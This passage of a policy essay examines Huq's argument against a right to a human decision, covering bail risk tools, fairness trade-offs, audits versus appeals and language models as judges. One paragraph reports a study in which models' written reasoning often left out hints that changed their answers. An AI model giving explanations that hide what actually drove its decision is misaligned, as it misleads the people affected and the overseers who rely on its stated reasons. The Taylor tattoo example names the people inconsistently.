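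Huq next argued that the state often gives no reasons at all. The Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, trial judges dismiss objections on the spot, and legislatures don't have to justify their statutes. Demanding reasons for everything, he wrote, would "choke the modern state." He also listed police street stops, which is an odd example because American law requires an officer to be able to give specific grounds for a stop if the person challenges it.

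He then considered a narrower demand, that the state should have sound reasons at least for criminal justice and welfare decisions. He argued that machine decisions can meet this demand because a tool's designers build the reasons into it. Settling the reasons in advance also makes it harder to change them to help or hurt a particular person.

The county tool from the start of this report shows the limits of that answer. Suppose it gives a defendant a high risk score because she moved house three times last year. The designers can explain why the county wants to predict missed court dates and why they included address history. But the algorithm worked out how much weight to give the moves, so none of the designers decided that three moves are a good reason to jail somebody. They also couldn't have anticipated her reply that she was escaping a violent partner and had never missed an appointment.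 The reasons they settled on in advance can justify having the tool without answering her objection.

She could still get a specific explanation of a machine's score. Changing one fact at a time might show that she would have fallen below the cutoff if she had moved once instead of three times. That would explain the score but not justify it, and somebody would still have to decide whether her reason for moving should count.

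Language models can now also write the part of a decision's reasons that concerns the individual. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for rulings on unemployment benefits. A tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supplies its own analysis. A human referee then signs or revises the decision. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

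Shany argues that an explanation should be intelligible to ordinary people and authentic, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision. A language model can easily give an intelligible explanation, but it is doubtful that the explanation will be authentic. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, but the study shows that a convincing explanation can omit a factor that changed the decision.

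Officials do this as well, so in one respect language models strengthen Huq's position. A claimant in Nevada would get reasons about her own case and could dispute them, even if they weren't the real cause. But in that case, proving them false might not stop the tool from making the same mistake about the next claimant. And the referee's signature means little if it only shows that someone spent five minutes on the file. Revising a recommendation also sets off an investigation into the discrepancy, which gives a busy referee another reason to sign it unchanged.

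### Evidence about one person

The defendant who moved three times could also object that the county is judging her by what other people did. Shany describes this as a tension with human dignity, because people may want to escape the groups that others place them in. Huq answered that everyone relies on generalizations, including people with good judgment. He added that an agency could give a machine evidence about the individual, and an official could rely on statistics. But he assumed for the sake of argument that humans have individualized evidence and machines have only statistics, and asked whether the difference would matter.

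Huq explained his answer with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, and a friend walking past believes it because they see it. Both have good grounds, but only the friend's evidence tracks the truth about that moment. If the screen had been another color, the friend would have noticed, while the owner would still have believed it was blue. If it turns out that the screen wasn't blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with their eyesight.

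Drawing on work by the philosophers Martin Smith and David Enoch (with coauthors), Huq argued that this matters when the state punishes people to deter others. To take an example that isn't Huq's, suppose a railway knows that nine in ten passengers on a train haven't paid the $3 fare. If it fines every passenger $50, those who bought tickets lose $53 and the rest lose $50. The railway is right about nine passengers in ten, but it has given them all a financial reason not to buy a ticket. An inspector who checks tickets has evidence that depends on what each passenger did, so honest passengers pay $3 and the others pay $50. Blame may need the same kind of evidence, since it is a response to what someone did.

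Huq argued that prediction is different because it concerns things nobody can observe yet, such as what a defendant in a bail decision might do next. Governments already use population statistics to justify seatbelt laws and school vaccination, and he saw no obvious reason why they shouldn't use them for bail and parole. He added that most of the state's machine decisions are predictions, so the laptop example can't support a general right to a human decision.

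The distinction is sound, but Huq infers too much from it. Seatbelt laws burden nearly everyone a little, while bail decisions based on statistics put some people in jail so that others will be safer. Huq also argues that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. The passenger who paid her fare would disagree, because she obeyed the law and was fined anyway.

Welfare agencies make predictions, but they also decide questions about the past, such as whether Catherine Taylor was the woman with a criminal record in Illinois. The database matched her name and birth date, and it would have returned the same match whether or not she was that woman. The housing employee who looked for a tattoo on her ankle had evidence that would have been different if she had been that woman.

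Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human judgment on separate grounds in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). Binns appeals to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier cases. An algorithm that learns from past cases can't do this, however much data it has, because it works by generalizing. Only human judgment can, which Binns sees as a reason to keep a human involved even if doing so doesn't improve accuracy.

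An example from the psychologist Paul Meehl shows the appeal of being treated as an individual. A formula predicts that a man will go to the movies this week because he nearly always does, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer doesn't need a record of past moviegoers with broken legs to see that the formula no longer applies.

Even so, the observer is relying on a generalization about broken legs. A caseworker who finds an applicant's story believable is probably also drawing on earlier applicants. Huq takes from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen a definition of treating someone as an individual, which is to consider all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Under that definition, a machine might do it better than a tired official. Binns needs the stronger claim that people can grasp what is unusual about a case without fitting it into a pattern.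 They sometimes seem to, although the overrides by probation officers and bail judges suggest that they also find exceptions where there are none. Binns also acknowledges that deciding each case on its own merits can be unfair, because officials may treat similar people differently.

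## Huq's alternative: a right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq rejected a general right to a human decision, but he still set limits on what machines should decide, based on what the technology could do. Within those limits, he suggested, people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

### Where machines should not decide

A tool learns from past cases, so Huq ruled out machine decisions where the state has too few cases or misleading records. He also ruled them out where what matters can't be measured well. Critics of software that grades teachers, for example, argue that there is no sound measure of how much a teacher contributed. Questions of cause and effect were another problem. In one study of hip replacements, machine learning could identify patients who would live long enough to benefit from surgery, but it couldn't estimate how much the surgery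 would help each of them, which a hospital would need to know to decide who goes first.

Huq also excluded ethical questions, which he thought machines wouldn't be able to answer in the foreseeable future. Many trials depend partly on such questions, so he saw no way for a machine to judge hard cases. In a footnote, he called some writing about robot judges "fanciful speculation." He thought the most sophisticated proposal for automating the law worked only because it assumed that law has a single goal, such as efficiency.

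Huq's limits concerning data have held up better than his ethical one. If a county never recorded which defendants came back to court, a more powerful model can't supply the missing outcomes. But language models can now write a competent argument about what is fair, and Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that Huq's ethical exclusion still holds. Huq held that the state should use whichever decision-maker is better, and he exempted moral questions largely because machines couldn't handle them. Once they can, his argument seems to extend to judging.

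### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's ruling fit precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, and sympathy did not. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls the model "a formalist" and says sympathy swayed the human judges a little.

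Whether that makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on whether sympathy should count, and the experiment can't settle that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. This is a serious problem for extending Huq's argument to judging. People can count mistakes about bail, which is why he could argue that machines make fewer of them.

Other experiments compared models with human answers, and the models did badly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72 percent on factual correctness but less than 40 percent on legal reasoning, and the human judges warned that the answers looked legitimate until read carefully. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could make a model read the same legal text very differently. Models have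 improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to current models.

Language models also have an advantage over risk scores because people can argue with them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), 20 model set-ups decided cases after reading the facts and opposing arguments from two AI advocates. The defendant who moved three times to escape a violent partner could tell such a system why she moved.

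Still, being able to write a sound judgment doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it. A law professor may understand a case better than the judge but can't send anyone to prison. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) likewise argues that sounding like a judge doesn't make an AI system fit to be one. In 2025 the US Senate Judiciary Committee rebuked two federal judges whose staff had used AI to draft orders containing factual errors. The committee wrote, "The Senate confirms federal judges – not computer software" (quoted in Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, 2026).

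The committee was describing who has the authority now. A legislature could try to give it to software, so a defender of human judges also needs a reason why it shouldn't. A lecture on the websites of the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) and the Law Society of NSW urges judges to embrace AI for efficiency, but holds that the rule of law requires resisting autonomous machine judging unless the parties give fully informed consent. That condition could work for two companies with a contract dispute, who might accept a machine's ruling as they now accept an arbitrator's. It works less well for bail, because a defendant may consent just to get out of jail.

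### What the alternative right requires

Huq's proposal covers the remaining decisions. He wrote that a well-calibrated tool must at least avoid relying on flawed training data and meet common industry standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. He called the idea tentative and left most of the detail for later work.

Huq's account of who would enforce the right changed. In the 2020 article, he calls the right "justiciable," meaning that a court could enforce it. The companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, argues that individual lawsuits are poorly suited to machine learning because the harm comes from design choices that affect everybody. It recommends regulation before a tool goes into use and group litigation afterward.

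Huq went further in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* (Psyche, 2021), preferring a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits. The reviewer would ask whether the designers had built in a high error rate and whether the errors fell mainly on vulnerable people. The designers would have to justify their choices against the best technology available. The natural remedy would be a better tool for everyone. Calling this a right is a little odd, since the person the tool misjudged might have no way to invoke it.

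The name is also confusing, because "calibration" has a narrower meaning in statistics. A risk score is calibrated in that sense if, for example, about 10 percent of the people it rates at a 10 percent risk go on to do what it predicts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of criminal risk tools report this.

A statistically calibrated tool can still be useless. If 15 percent of a county's defendants miss court, a tool that gives every defendant a 15 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish one defendant from another. It would presumably fail Huq's test, which also covers performance. A calibrated score might also fail for other reasons, such as its use of private medical records.

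### Why equality is hard to satisfy

Equality is the hardest of Huq's requirements, because a tool can treat two groups equally by some measures and very unequally by another. Suppose a tool flags people as high-risk. In each of two groups, 80 percent of the people it flags are truly high-risk, and it flags 80 percent of those who are. Half of the first group is high-risk, compared with a fifth of the second. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are as follows.

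| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Truly low-risk | 500 | 800 |
| High-risk people flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Low-risk people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of high-risk people caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of low-risk people wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A low-risk person in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Nobody designed the tool to do this. Let *p* be the share of a group that is truly high-risk, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *c* the share of high-risk people the tool catches. Then

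share of low-risk people wrongly flagged = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *c*

If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, the result depends on *p*, so it differs between the groups unless they have the same share of high-risk people or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

The county could equalize the rate of wrongful flags, but it would have to give up something else. It could raise the share of low-risk people flagged in the second group to 20 percent. That group would then have 160 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, so a flag would be right only half the time. Or it could cut the share to 5 percent in the first group while keeping 80 percent of flags correct. The tool would then catch only 100 of that group's 500 high-risk people.

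Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result in 2016. As Cox notes, the same limit applies to human decision-makers, so it is no reason to prefer a human. A further practical difficulty is that nobody observes who is "truly" high-risk. Analysts often use rearrest instead, which partly reflects where the police make arrests.

Huq (2019) proposed judging a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification instead of by abstract definitions of fairness. That at least gives the county a reason to choose one measure over another. The county would have to consider, for instance, how jailing the 100 wrongly flagged people in the first group affects their jobs and families. But an auditor can't determine those effects from a table of error rates, and they may take years to appear.

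Cox's more fundamental objection is that calibrating a tool means making trade-offs like these, and officials may not know which trade-offs are right. Promising a "better" decision does little to reassure people who are unsure what better means. Cox also argues that it is irrational for officials simply to pick the theory they find most plausible and build it into the machine.

Suppose a county is 60 percent confident in a theory of fairness under which designs A and B are equally good, and 40 percent confident in one under which A is seriously unfair. If it follows only the likelier theory, it may choose A, although B is just as good under that theory and better under the other. Even if the likelier theory slightly favored A, the risk of serious injustice might be a good reason to choose B.

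Cox therefore wants officials to ask how much they should settle at once. Installing a tool commits the county to one answer in thousands of cases, while a judge can decide one case without settling later ones. This is a good reason for caution about automation, though Cox offers no general solution. However, a judge who decides case by case may treat two similar defendants differently.

### Repairing the tool or reopening the case

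Huq prefers system-wide review mainly because an individual appeal can correct one decision without fixing the tool. If the county's tool ignores the reason people moved house, releasing one woman on appeal helps her but leaves the next person with the same problem. The county should improve the data or change what the tool considers. Appeals also take time that staff could spend testing the tool, and Huq fears that they might delay the repair.

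Appeals also miss some errors. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, the International Baccalaureate estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from statistical data. A similar switch for British A-levels drew complaints of racial bias. Huq considered a hypothetical formula of this kind that favored wealthy schools. Students with unfairly low grades could appeal, but nobody would appeal an inflated grade, so those errors would remain. An audit could find both the inflated grades and the unfairly low ones.

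Some unfairness is visible only across many cases. A wrongly flagged person in the first group can't tell from their own file that such mistakes are four times as common in that group. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that group lawsuits can remedy harms of this kind, as Huq also hoped.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) accept the need for system-wide regulation but also want an individual right to contest decisions. They model it on due process and describe four versions, which differ in how precisely the law spells out the process and in whether it guarantees only a procedure or also substantive rights. One of their case studies is the American law that lets people dispute credit card charges. To defeat their proposal, which keeps the audits, Huq has to show that appeals do more harm than good even alongside audits, not just that audits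 find errors that appeals miss.

MiDAS, the system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, makes that hard to believe. Huq discusses it in the Psyche essay. Between 2013 and 2015, it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85 percent of those flags were wrong. Huq pointed out that people working with MiDAS also had a false-fraud rate of roughly 44 percent, which he compared to flipping a coin. But that is about half the machine's rate. The comparison is imperfect because the people may have handled different claims. Still, when about 85 percent of a machine's fraud flags are wrong, even a poor reviewer is likely to correct more errors than they add.

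Huq could rightly reply that Michigan should have fixed or scrapped MiDAS, but somebody had to discover the problem first. The state agency had little reason to look, because its revenue from fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Huq allowed that individual review might be a "diagnostic tool" alongside audits. If no one could appeal, auditors would have to think of every fault themselves, including ones a claimant would notice immediately.

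Some faults are also too rare to repair. Cox gives the example of a self-driving car that can't cope with kangaroos. It may still be worth using if it handles squirrels, which are far more common, better than people do. That is a fair defense of accepting a machine's rare faults, but an official can reopen a bail decision, unlike a collision. The county can let the tool handle the common cases and let people appeal the strange ones, though it would have to pay for the appeals and accept that some people will tell false stories in them.

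### Slowing the state down

Some arguments for human decisions concern the power of the state more than the person affected. One is that people are slow and expensive, so a government that needs an official for every decision will make fewer decisions. Huq agreed that this can be valuable. He thought there might be an obligation to keep a human in charge of lethal drones if that led to fewer strikes without seriously harming a war effort. But requiring an official can also delay a family's housing voucher, so he denied that the argument supports a general right to a human decision.

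Human judgment may also keep the law open to revision. Designers have to specify a prediction tool's goal in advance, whereas officials can apply a vague word like "dangerous" and gradually change what it covers. That gives people outside the legislature some power to resist or update a law. Huq replied that a political system can provide other ways to reconsider a law. Language models complicate the argument because they can apply vague words too. But if every court consulted the same model, an update to it could change the law's meaning in all of them at once. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) warn that private interests inevitably shape these models, making them unreliable for deciding what words mean.

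Huq sympathized with the worry that machine learning favors already powerful institutions because they have the data and the computers. But he doubted that individuals could do much about it by each exercising a right separately. Half a century of procedural rights for criminal defendants suggested to him that a state blocked from using one method finds another way to get what it wants. He also found consent-based privacy laws discouraging, because people value their own data inconsistently. He thought it would be more direct to break up concentrations of power or redistribute the gains from prediction.

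This is persuasive about appeals but less so about a rule that excludes machines from a type of decision, because such a rule slows the state down whether or not anyone objects. If a rule had required a person to investigate every fraud accusation, Michigan probably would not have made so many so quickly.

Even without a general right to a human decision, not everyone is subject to the same automation. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe elites' ability to get human treatment where others get automation, with examples from legal services and content moderation. Huq worried that richer people would use appeals more, but they may be able to reach a human without any right to one.

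### A right to be judged by a machine

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, shares Huq's view. In his essay in The Regulatory Review, he predicts that the public will demand machine decisions. He points out that some people already wait years for an agency to rule on their case, and that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. That finding is encouraging for refund disputes, but a defendant can't choose another court the way an unhappy buyer can choose another shop.

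*Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024) proposes turning the idea into law. People could demand AI where it outperforms humans, agencies would have a duty to use it, and in some circumstances the law would forbid human intervention. Lobel's model is aviation, where planes must be on autopilot to fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically. Lobel also supports automatically clearing the criminal records of people who qualify, which would help those who don't know they can apply.

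Lobel is right that most laws on AI address the risks of using it but not the risks of continuing without it. But instruments can measure whether a plane is at the right altitude, while nothing comparable can check whether someone deserves a longer sentence. Even where a machine has the better record, forbidding human intervention goes well beyond anything Huq defended. If a housing authority's database made fewer mistakes than its staff, the authority would still have had good reason to let Wanda Taylor check an applicant's ankle for a tattoo.
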